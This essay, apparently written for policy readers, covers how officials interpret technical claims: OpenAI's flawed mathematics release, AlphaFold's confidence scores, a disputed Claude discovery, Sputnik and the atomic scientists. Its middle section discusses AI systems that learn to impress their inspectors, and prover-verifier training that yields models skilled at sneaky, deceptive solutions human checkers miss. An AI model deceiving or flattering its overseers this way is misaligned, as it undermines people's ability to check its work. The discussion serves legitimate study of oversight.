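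The first failures came on 7 October, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, a mix-up of plus and minus. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. None of the three had a Lean proof, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix proofs, hypotheses, statements and citations. Accounts differ about who found the errors. OpenAI credits its own audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae, relaying *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

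Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, about 2%, were known to be bad, but the true share could be higher because nobody had read most of them. Mowshowitz thinks the model's checking must be pretty good, since plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found a lot more by now. This argument is reasonable, but only for the manuscripts that people can read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands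 of problems on which the model failed. Without that list, outsiders can't tell how reliable the model is.

Some of the papers are useful before anybody understands them. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the *Financial Times* that a result on the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, had removed technical complications from his own work. He also said the result was still unchecked and he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof (72news.ru, *FT*, 2026).

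Officials must also work out which results matter. Multiplying two tables of numbers with n rows and columns, the operation that takes up most of the computing in AI, takes n³ steps by the school method. The best known method took roughly n^2.37 steps, and one manuscript lowers the exponent to 2.25. As Mowshowitz reports, nobody had found a case in which the new method is faster in practice. Only a specialist would know to ask about that, so an official planning for chip demand might conclude that computing is about to become much cheaper.

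She can't just ask a chatbot, either. When Lee asked ChatGPT about the release, it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". But Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich, the mathematics chair at Rutgers University, said of one result that a human author would have won an instant Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics. The release did not make the front pages because, according to Mowshowitz, no one in the news business knew what it meant or thought readers would care.

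### AlphaFold's confidence scores

DeepMind's AlphaFold estimates the accuracy of its own prediction for each residue in a protein chain. The estimate is a score from 0 to 100 called the pLDDT, short for "predicted local distance difference test".

The underlying measure, lDDT, needs a laboratory structure to compare with. For each residue, software takes the distances to atoms within 15 ångströms and calculates the share that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The score is the average of the four shares, much as in CASP's GDT_HA. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on known structures to estimate this score without a laboratory structure, and the estimate is called pLDDT. A pLDDT above 90 means very high confidence, 70 to 90 is good, and anything below 50 means the shape should be ignored. The public database colours structures by pLDDT, from dark blue for the highest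 scores to orange for the lowest.

Users can rely on AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, only because it has been compared with experiments. In their 2021 paper, John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind checked 10,795 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76 between predicted and actual scores, which is good but far from perfect. Only 58% of the residues in human proteins received a confident prediction, so users know to be careful with the other 42%. Many of those belong to stretches with no fixed shape, for which a low score is correct. The score also covers only a residue's neighbourhood. Two halves of a protein can both score highly and still sit at the wrong angle to each other, so AlphaFold reports a separate error estimate for their relative position.

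A human-blind AI could produce scores like these, because they concern its own errors and not anyone's opinions, but they would need the same kind of track record. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research problems that specialists had solved but not published. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such attempts are correct without expert review. After experts had commented, the company thought at least five attempts were probably right. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one attempt the company had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

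### Who found the enzymes?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, about 950 AI agents picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed these to 20. One agent flagged a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic thought the system might offer a new way to edit genes, as CRISPR does, and shares in gene-editing companies fell.

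Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group hadn't published, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that he worried Anthropic had trained later models on that material. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work, and notes that Anthropic accepts that the enzyme was already known. The company claims credit for the pattern beside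 it, which Mestre says his group had found more than a year earlier.

Nobody in the dispute doubts that the pattern exists, and Mestre's complaint that the two findings are essentially the same supports it. Laboratories can settle what the system does, which is still an open scientific question, but no experiment on the enzyme will determine who deserves the credit. That depends on unpublished drafts, on chat records that only Anthropic and the Copenhagen group hold, and on how much help a discoverer may have had.

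Who deserves credit matters to policy because officials may treat such announcements as evidence of what AI can do. Governments should expect many more discoveries of the same kind if Claude worked the pattern out from raw sequences, but fewer if it repeated what a doctoral student had typed into it, in which case they should perhaps worry more about data protection. I think the evidence published so far favours Anthropic's account, but most of it consists of Anthropic's own statements.

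Claims of novelty have been wrong even when nobody suspected a leak. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A proof checker would not have caught the mistake, because the solutions were correct.

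### Why a system that cannot flatter is easier to audit

Kumar and Garrabrant's case for AI that doesn't model humans rests partly on these limits to human checking. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, they imagine an AI that designs a city's transit network. Its developers test it on made-up cities, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments. If the system has learned what people approve of, the designs may look good partly because it is skilled at impressing people. If it knows nothing about its inspectors, it is harder to explain why a bad design would look good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the first case to a student who studies past papers instead of the subject, so that a higher score is weaker evidence of what she knows.

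The argument is easy to put in numbers. Let p be the share of a system's designs that are good, g the chance that a good design looks good to the inspectors, and b the chance that a bad one does. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a good-looking design really is good is

pg / (pg + (1 − p)b)

Here are four systems, with invented figures:

| System | p | g | b | Chance that a good-looking design is good |
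|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing of its inspectors | 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| Models its inspectors | 10% | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Models its inspectors, and is better at design | 60% | 90% | 60% | 69% |
| Knows nothing of its inspectors, and explains itself badly | 10% | 30% | 5% | 40% |

The first two rows show Kumar and Garrabrant's argument, and the third shows the most obvious reply. They concede that modelling people may be the best way for a system to perform well, and being right more often can make up for being more persuasive. However, the inspectors can't observe p, so they have to trust that the developers succeeded, and they need less of that trust with a human-blind system.

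Blinding a system to its inspectors doesn't remove the problem entirely. When inspectors reject a design, the developers debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours systems whose mistakes the inspectors miss. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They think it is weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its inspectors, because it acts only between versions.

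The last row shows the drawback of a system that has no information about its readers. Such a system can't predict which step will puzzle them or which example would help, so it can't fit an explanation to them. In the example, inspectors would throw away 70% of its good designs and be less sure of the ones they kept. OpenAI's manuscripts have already had a similar problem, although the model that wrote them was certainly not human-blind. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

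Formal proofs mostly avoid the trade-off, because persuasive presentation has no effect on the kernel that checks them and b is close to zero. Transit networks and policy proposals have no comparable checker.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers could also train a model to produce work that a weaker judge can check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school maths problems with a prover-verifier game. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions for a much smaller model, the verifier, to judge. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong solutions in its sneaky role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

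The researchers also showed solutions to people who had limited time to judge them. These people made nearly twice as many mistakes when the strong model had been trained only to get the right answer as they did with a less heavily trained model. Training with the game kept the solutions almost as easy to check as before, but the model gained only about half as much accuracy, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions as training went on, so the method that trains a model to explain clearly also produces one that is skilled at deceiving. The tests used school problems with known answers, which are very different from the problems of a transit network.

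The Chinese company DeepSeek took up a related idea in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2. It trained one model to find faults in written proofs and another to check that the faults were real, then trained the prover to find and fix faults in its own work. DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a hard math contest for undergraduates. This method helps most when a proof is too informal for Lean to check, but the reader has to trust the AI judge.

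*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes reducing this tax by training one model only to solve problems and a second, a translator, to rewrite the solutions so that a weaker checker can follow them, without changing the answers. The same split might suit a human-blind AI. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested in 2019 that some safety methods might work without human models if an algorithm took over the judging. A solver could learn from an algorithmic checker without learning about people. The translator would have to know something about its readers, so the risk of manipulation would shift to it. Inspectors could at least compare the translator's version with the solver's original, provided that someone could still read the original.

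## How the press and politicians turned Sputnik into a crisis

The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit on 4 October 1957, and anyone with the right radio receiver could confirm this by picking up its signal. Within a year the United States had a new military research agency, a new space agency and a new law that funded science teaching. Sputnik is the best-known example of a technical feat prompting a government to act. But the launch itself proved rather little, and many people argued that autumn about what it meant.

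### What the satellite could do

Sputnik was an aluminium ball 22 inches across, weighing about 184 pounds, with four antennas and a radio transmitter that beeped. It carried no camera or weapon, and it burned up after three months. According to a history by NASA, the US space agency, it had passed over the United States twice, unnoticed, before Moscow announced it. American scientists heard the news at a reception in the Soviet embassy in Washington, after the *New York Times* telephoned one of its reporters there. They went up to the roof to look for the satellite but couldn't see it.

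The rocket that launched Sputnik mattered more than the satellite. Soviet engineers had built the R-7 as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit is powerful enough to send a heavy object to another continent. But a usable weapon also needs a warhead that fits and guidance good enough to bring it down near its target, and according to Cornell University Press' *Eisenhower for Our Time*, the Soviet Union had neither yet. Its engineers had built such a big rocket partly because they couldn't make their instruments small and light. The R-7 never became a practical missile. According to NASA, the Soviet Union deployed only four and soon withdrew them because they took too long to prepare for launch and were easy to destroy on the ground.

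### What Eisenhower couldn't tell anyone

President Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican and a former general, knew much of this. Since 1956 American U-2 spy planes had been photographing strips of the Soviet Union 3,000 miles long from 70,000 feet. The photographs showed that the Soviet Union was still in the early stages of testing ICBMs and had made no preparations to deploy them. It was at most a few months ahead. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, advised Eisenhower to tell the public about the flights, but Eisenhower refused because that would have endangered the programme. He wrote to a friend that some of the things he couldn't mention would do much to calm people.

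Eisenhower also had a reason to be pleased. The U-2 flights violated Soviet airspace, and he hoped to replace them with reconnaissance satellites, which would be much safer if other countries accepted that a satellite may cross their territory without permission. Sputnik crossed dozens of borders, and no government protested. On 8 October, after talking to Eisenhower, deputy secretary of defense Donald Quarles wrote that the Russians had unintentionally "done us a good turn". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *What Eisenhower Did Not Reveal*, records declassified decades later indicate that Eisenhower had expected the launch and even welcomed it. He had not expected the alarm it caused.

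### The first five weeks

The White House first called the launch a matter of scientific interest. On 5 October the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote *Draft Statements on the Soviet Satellite* (1957), and he sent it to the president's press secretary three days later. He argued that the launch involved no basic discovery and that the value of a satellite would be doubtful for a long time. He attributed the Soviet lead to captured German rocket expertise and to a dictatorship's power to direct its people's work. The White House never issued the draft, but officials based much of what they said on it.

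Their critics moved faster. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator from Missouri, called the launch more proof of growing Communist superiority in missiles, blamed cuts in the defence budget and asked for a Senate investigation. Newspapers including the *Chicago Daily Tribune* took the satellite as evidence that the Russians had an ICBM. Within 48 hours, according to Wilkinson's *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*, the American media were presenting it as evidence of Soviet missile superiority. The *New York Times* gave the story a headline three rows deep, but the *Milwaukee Sentinel* ran only a short article on page three. In NASA's historical account, the furor "took several days to build" while opinion-makers struggled to fit the event into the larger question of national security.

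On 9 October Eisenhower faced 245 reporters, and the first asked what he was going to do about Sputnik. According to the transcript in *The President's News Conference* (1957), he replied with a history of the American satellite budget, which had grown from $22 million to $110 million. He said that the satellite was a scientific project, that he had never thought of it as a race, and that the Russians had only put "one small ball in the air". Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions about security, "not one iota". He also pointed out that a missile's military usefulness is unknown until somebody knows how accurate it is.

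But Eisenhower also said that the Russians might have gained a great psychological advantage and that the launch proved they had very powerful rockets. He wished the United States were further ahead with missiles. When a reporter asked whether satellites would be important for spying, he said that was a long way off, although he had asked Quarles about a reconnaissance satellite the day before. The *New York Post* agreed with him that Sputnik couldn't hurt anyone, but said the country was still uneasy and blamed poor planning, faulty education and a shortage of scientists.

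Eisenhower was right about the danger, but his listeners couldn't check because the evidence that supported him was secret. Secrecy soon made things worse. On 21 October the trade magazine *Aviation Week* revealed that American radar stations in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile launches for two years. Its editor, Robert Hotz, was furious that the government had known and hadn't told the public.

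On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which weighed about 1,120 pounds and carried a dog called Laika. Soviet leaders had regarded the first Sputnik as a "scientific amusement", the son of the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev recalled, but the outcry in the American press helped persuade them to launch another, according to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007). Sputnik 2 weighed roughly as much as an American warhead, so it was stronger evidence of what Soviet rockets could carry. However, the NASA historian Erik Conway told the magazine that the Russians expected to need a warhead more than twice that weight because their electronics were cruder.

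On 7 November, Eisenhower announced on television that James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would become his science adviser, and that one official would direct all missile development. That same day his National Security Council discussed the Gaither Report, which he had commissioned as a study of fallout shelters. It instead recommended spending an extra $3–5 billion a year on defence, mostly on missiles and bombers. The secret report leaked, and in December the *Washington Post* wrote that it portrayed the country as in the gravest danger in its history. Eisenhower eventually accepted an increase of about $2 billion that he thought unnecessary. His critics' claim of a "missile gap" outlasted his presidency.

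### Johnson's hearings and the Vanguard explosion

Senate Majority Leader Lyndon Johnson heard about Sputnik on the radio while hosting a barbecue at his Texas ranch. He later wrote that the sky seemed "almost alien" that night. According to one of his aides, cited by NASA, he began planning a public investigation the same night. He and Symington were both likely presidential candidates in 1960. Symington wanted the full Armed Services Committee to investigate, but Johnson arranged for a subcommittee he chaired to do it.

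The hearings opened on 25 November, the day Eisenhower had a mild stroke. Johnson tried to appear bipartisan so that Symington, who blamed Eisenhower, and the Republicans, who blamed his predecessor Harry Truman, would both seem to be playing politics. According to Launius's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, the subcommittee nevertheless found serious underfunding and a muddled organisation, and blamed the president and his party. Launius thinks Johnson was genuinely concerned but also saw an opportunity. The Republicans had won in 1952 partly by accusing the Democrats of losing ground to communism, and Johnson could now make the same accusation against them.

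The White House tried to answer with its own demonstration, inviting the press to watch the launch of Vanguard, the American satellite rocket, on 6 December. Vanguard rose about three feet, then fell apart in flames. Newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik". Unlike the engineers behind Britain's flask crash of 1984, the White House had invited cameras to a first attempt. The explosion had no bearing on American missiles, because Vanguard was a new rocket that the navy had developed separately, but few viewers knew that.

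On 28 December Killian reported to Eisenhower that progress on missiles was "impressive", and that the United States was probably behind because it had started later, not because its technology was worse. On 7 January Johnson told Senate Democrats that whoever won the race for space would have total control over the earth. The Army put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January.

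### How worried the public was

The earliest official evidence is *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), which the U.S. Information Agency, responsible for American publicity abroad, finished on 17 October. It concluded that many people in the United States accepted Soviet claims of superiority, that allies worried about the military balance, that Soviet propaganda had become more believable and that American prestige had suffered badly. It also found that near-hysteria in the United States was making friendly countries more anxious, which suggests that foreigners were reacting partly to the Americans' reaction. The analysis was informal, and the agency did it in under two weeks with little to go on apart from newspapers and officials.

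The polls give a calmer picture. Donald Michael, a social psychologist, summarised several of them at a Washington seminar a year later, according to International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958):

- In Baltimore only about 17% of people had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and the launch barely changed that.
- Gallup found that half of a sample in Washington and Chicago thought Sputnik a blow to American prestige, and that 60% expected the United States to make the next big advance.
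- In Minnesota, 65% thought the United States could put up a satellite within 30 days.
- The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13% thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36% that it was behind but would catch up, and 46% that it was at least level.

Michael concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington, not among the general public. He thought policymakers had relied on newspapers and mistaken the amount of coverage for the amount of public concern.

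A survey by the pollster Claude Robinson, begun in the days after Sputnik's launch and extended after Explorer's, found that 95% of Americans knew about Sputnik and 40% had dismissed it without serious thought. About 80% thought the United States was at least even with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. These figures are close to Opinion Research's, but Robinson ran that company, so both sets may come from the same survey. Eisenhower's Gallup approval fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November, but that year he had also sent troops to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock, and the economy had weakened. Robinson thought Sputnik had not lowered his approval further.

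This evidence is limited because several of the samples were local, Michael gave no sample sizes, and people may not admit to a pollster that they are frightened. Samuel Lubell, a journalist who interviewed voters, thought people in New Jersey were hiding some misgivings. But the poll results are much more consistent with one another than with the headlines.

### Who wanted what

Eisenhower's critics agreed that Sputnik was serious, but they wanted very different things. The positions below come from Cornell University Press and Wilkinson.

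| Who | What they took Sputnik to mean | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Symington | Budget cuts had let the Russians take the lead in missiles | A Senate investigation |
| Robert Hotz of *Aviation Week* | The country was losing a technological race | An investigation and a review of weapons research |
| The Army | Officials had unfairly passed over its rockets | The leading role in space |
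| The Air Force | Whoever controls air and space protects the land below | The leading role in space |
| Isidor Rabi, a physicist who advised the government | The president needed regular scientific advice | A presidential science adviser |
| Advocates of federal money for schools | American schools had neglected science and mathematics | Scholarships, teacher training and equipment |
| Some newspaper readers | Weapons in space would threaten everyone | Disarmament and international control |

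The Army and the Air Force drew incompatible conclusions, each favouring itself. Von Braun's Army team wanted to launch a satellite at once. The Air Force created a Directorate of Astronautics, but within a week the Defense Department ordered it to withdraw the directorate.

### What existed before the launch

Three institutions came out of the crisis, and the launch contributed something different to each.

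The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) addressed a complaint that was years old. The Army, Navy and Air Force had been building rival missiles, more than 40 by 1950, many for the same purpose. Eisenhower disliked the cost, and before Sputnik he had appointed experts to choose between two competing medium-range missiles, but they hadn't decided. Neil McElroy, who became secretary of defense the month Sputnik was launched, moved advanced research out of the services and into ARPA, which also ran military space projects for its first year. The agency still seems to have been a response to the launch, which had embarrassed the services and made it easier for a newcomer to overrule them.

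NASA's origins predate Sputnik. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a small federal body founded in 1915, had been moving into space research during the 1950s, and the American satellite programme dated from 1955. But Eisenhower didn't want a civilian space agency. As late as 4 February 1958 he told Republican leaders that space was mainly a defence matter, and that he would rather have a good Redstone missile than hit the moon. Democratic senators were meanwhile proposing to give space to the Atomic Energy Commission or a new science department. Killian and the other science advisers recommended enlarging NACA, and Eisenhower agreed in March. NACA's general counsel, Paul Dembling, played a principal role in drafting the bill, according to NASA (2023), while Eilene Galloway, a specialist at the Library of Congress, advised Johnson. Johnson insisted on a council to advise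 the president on space, which Eisenhower accepted to speed the bill along. Both houses passed the final version unanimously, and Eisenhower signed it on 29 July. The new agency took its staff and laboratories from NACA, but it was the Sputnik launch, or the furor over it, that won the votes in Congress and put pressure on a reluctant president.

The National Defense Education Act is the clearest case of an existing plan being attached to a new problem. Eisenhower had proposed federal aid for building classrooms, but amendments about desegregation had held it up in Congress for two years. Marion Folsom, his secretary of health, education and welfare, later recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided before Sputnik to switch to mathematics and science. This is one official's memory, and he had reason to present the plan as more than a reaction to Sputnik. But nobody disputes that the classroom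 bills had stalled, or that by the time Folsom took his plan to the cabinet, members of Congress wanted to be seen catching up with the Russians. In January 1958 Eisenhower sent Congress a four-year, $1.6 billion programme. The House turned its 10,000 scholarships a year into loans, and Eisenhower signed the act on 2 September.

### Whether there was a panic

Historians have argued about how much of the crisis was real. In *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993), Robert Divine defended Eisenhower's judgement because the United States was not appreciably behind in missiles and Eisenhower resisted hasty and extreme measures. But Divine thought Eisenhower failed a crucial test of leadership because he couldn't convince Americans that they were safe. Launius is harsher about the public mood, considers "hysteria" the only word for it, and thinks the launch created only an illusion of a technological gap.

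Yanek Mieczkowski argues that the vast majority of Americans never panicked, and that politicians and journalists created the crisis, some sincerely and others because they saw that Eisenhower was vulnerable. The defence industry and scientists joined in, hoping for money. In 2024 Wilkinson studied newspapers, magazines and readers' letters and found mixed reactions. One reader feared that Soviet satellites would beam rays that turned America's atomic bombs into useless lumps. Others wrote in to correct him, to defend Eisenhower or to ask for disarmament. Letters to editors come from people who feel strongly enough to write, so they show the range of views but not how common each was.

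Shanahan (2014) argues in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track* that Eisenhower had an active space policy of his own, which historians have wrongly treated as a response to Sputnik. The reconnaissance satellites support this view, but the decision to create NASA fits it less well, given what Eisenhower was saying in February 1958.

The polls support Mieczkowski's account over Launius's. They also weaken Divine's criticism a little, because most of the public seems to have been fairly calm regardless of what Eisenhower said. But he did lose the argument among editors, and among the senators and officials who wrote the laws and the budget.

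### What the launch did unaided

Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had powerful rockets, which Soviet announcements had not done. In August 1957 the Soviet Union had claimed a successful ICBM test, and some American officials didn't believe it. The outgoing defense secretary, Charles Wilson, still doubted on 8 October that the Russians had such a missile. Asked about the test the next day, Eisenhower said "we weren't invited to witness it". But everybody could track a satellite, and he conceded at once that the Russians had powerful rockets. Khrushchev told the *New York Times* that only technically ignorant people could doubt it now.

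The launch also moved the administration to act where an argument had failed. In 1954 Wernher von Braun, the German engineer who led the Army's rocket team, had proposed launching a satellite by 1956 and warned of "a blow to U.S. prestige" if another country did it first, according to American Heritage. In September 1956 one of the Army's rockets climbed 682 miles, high enough to release a satellite, but von Braun's superiors had warned him not to put one in the nose cone. After Sputnik, Quarles admitted to Eisenhower that the Army could have launched a satellite a year or more earlier. On 8 October 1957, the day before he told reporters that there was no race, Eisenhower asked Wilson to have the Army get a rocket ready.

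No one had to argue for the right to fly satellites over other countries. Governments accepted it by not objecting, and a public campaign for it might well have provoked objections.

Nobody could tell from Sputnik whether the Russians had accurate missiles, whether Eisenhower had spent too little, or whether American children were learning enough physics. Yet when Robinson asked why the United States was behind in missiles, 69% of people blamed science education and 39% blamed Eisenhower's leadership. Those who blamed education had probably picked up the explanation from newspapers, which had been printing it since October.

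The engineers who built Sputnik were not trying to reform American schools, and Soviet leaders didn't foresee the uproar. In that respect they were like a human-blind AI. They caused the alarm, but other people chose the remedies, most of which Soviet leaders can't have liked. By the early 1960s the United States was testing the rockets that would take its astronauts to the moon. Conway told Scientific American that this shocked the Soviets in turn, because they had assumed the American programme was just propaganda.

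## How scientists interpreted the atomic bomb for Congress and the public

Unlike the engineers who built Sputnik, who left others to interpret it, some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb tried to influence how it would be understood before anyone outside the project had seen it. They failed in June 1945 but had more success after Hiroshima, when they took their case to Congress and the public.

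### The proposal to show the bomb first

By the spring of 1945, scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory had largely finished their share of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb, and some began to think about the years after the war. Seven formed a committee under James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had fled Germany. Its members included Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the committee's report.

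In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) used the physics of the bomb to argue for an international agreement. They argued that the secret wouldn't last, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic facts and the Soviet Union could retrace the American work within a few years. Scientists could promise no defence, and having the most bombs wouldn't make the country safe, since a rival who feared being outgunned might strike first. Unless Americans were willing to scatter their industry and population across the continent, the only protection was an agreement with real controls. The committee thought every great power would want one and that only a lack of trust prevented it.

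The committee argued that if the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would hardly believe that it wanted such weapons abolished. It proposed exploding one in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations, which at the time meant the wartime alliance. The United States could then say that it had the weapon but had not used it. It could still use the bomb on Japan later if its allies and the American public agreed, perhaps after an ultimatum.

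The committee also argued that if an agreement was unlikely, any early explosion, even in a desert, would start an arms race. The United States would then do better to keep quiet and build up its lead, unless it couldn't get funding without a demonstration. Since the physics was the same whether or not an agreement was likely, the advice depended on a forecast of what other governments would agree to, which physicists had no special ability to make.

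They were also not especially good at forecasting American opinion. They cited polls showing that Americans would disapprove of using poison gas on Japan even if it shortened the war, and thought people might feel the same way about the bomb. But *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) recounts that even the atomic scientists, with some exceptions, at first supported the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

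### Why the government rejected a demonstration

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report with a covering letter that set out his own doubts. Compton also wanted a demonstration, but on a real target. He feared that without a "military demonstration" the world would not see why it had to make sacrifices for lasting peace, a concern that the historian Alex Wellerstein highlights on his blog Nuclear Secrecy.

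Stimson asked a panel of four physicists for advice: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory. On 16 June they answered in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that they could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. They also said they had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised.

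In *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima*, von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out that Franck's committee wanted a demonstration to impress America's allies so that they would accept controls after the war, while the panel considered whether one would make Japan surrender. An explosion that failed to make Japan surrender might still have persuaded the allies.

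The panel may not have been unanimous. Karl Darrow, a friend of Lawrence, wrote on 9 August that Lawrence had favoured a demonstration and argued about it with the others for about an hour. Eight days later, after Japan had surrendered, Lawrence replied that the discussion had lasted perhaps ten minutes. He said Oppenheimer had argued hardest that only destroying a city would be convincing.

There were also practical objections. Stimson (1947) wrote in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* that a bomb dropped from an aircraft might not go off, since the New Mexico test could not check the mechanism for exploding it at a set height. He wrote that nothing would have done more harm than a warning followed by a dud, and that the United States had "no bombs to waste". According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, officials also worried that the Japanese might shoot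 down the plane or move American prisoners into the area.

The shortage of bombs was brief. Wellerstein notes that a third bomb would have been ready by 17 or 18 August, so a demonstration would have meant a delay of about a week, and the invasion of Japan wasn't due until 1 November.

A harder problem was that the audience might refuse to believe what it saw. Von Hippel and Yoshida considered two possible sites for a demonstration. The fireball from a bomb exploded at night over Tokyo Bay would have faded to about a tenth of its peak brightness within eight seconds. Only a few officials would have happened to see it, and they would have found no damage in the morning. A bomb over the forested mountains within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have left an area of flattened, burned trees 3 kilometres across for anyone to inspect. They think this might have had as much effect as bombing two distant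 cities.

Real destruction did not convince everybody at once, either. The Japanese army described the damage at Hiroshima accurately, but its leaders reportedly told the cabinet that the bomb could have been conventional. Many historians think the Soviet attack on Japanese-occupied Manchuria on 8 August contributed more to the surrender than the two bombs did. Others give the bombs more weight, so it is unclear how well Compton's kind of demonstration worked.

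The proposal probably never had much chance. On 1 June, ten days before Franck's group finished writing, Stimson's Interim Committee on atomic policy had recommended bombing Japan without warning. Wellerstein says that nobody put the idea of a demonstration to President Truman. Stimson claimed that officials had considered it carefully, but his article was itself meant to persuade. According to History News Network, the administration commissioned it to quiet criticism of the bombings, a young McGeorge Bundy wrote most of it, and Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, edited the draft.

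### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

Before Hiroshima, physicists had advised governments on atomic weapons in confidence, as Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did in their 1940 memorandum to the British. Afterward they could speak in public, but according to Drueding's *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004), they mostly kept quiet for two months because the War Department had asked them to.

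That changed on 3 October 1945, when the May-Johnson bill reached Congress with Truman's support. It would have given control of atomic energy to a commission on which military officers could serve, and set prison terms of up to ten years for breaking its secrecy rules. Andrew May, the bill's House sponsor, allowed a single day of hearings in his committee. Groves and two senior government scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, spoke in favour.

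Scientists at the project's laboratories had already formed associations and now coordinated by telegram and telephone. The debate lasted longest at Los Alamos because many people there were loyal to Oppenheimer, who supported the bill. By the end of October the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. They also founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary. *Atomic Scientists Form Federation*, a press report of 8 November in Papers Past, claimed that the federation included more than 90% of the 1,300 scientific workers who had produced the bomb. By January 1946 it had grown into the Federation of American Scientists.

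Most of these lobbyists were young and unknown. Drueding found that only six of the 23 delegates in the Washington office that November were 35 or older. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, who already had influence in government, did not join them. The delegates dined with politicians, wrote to newspapers, lectured to citizens' groups and spoke on the radio. They also published a book, *One World or None*, and Albert Einstein chaired a committee that raised money. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the movement's magazine, names Rabinowitch as its founding editor. On 1 May 1946 it published the previously secret Franck Report.

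May gave in and added a second day of hearings on 18 October, when Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson testified that the bill would keep young scientists out of the field. According to TIME's *The Atomic Age*, the House committee received a flood of protests and began overhauling the bill. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, among the groups that backed the scientists. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November.

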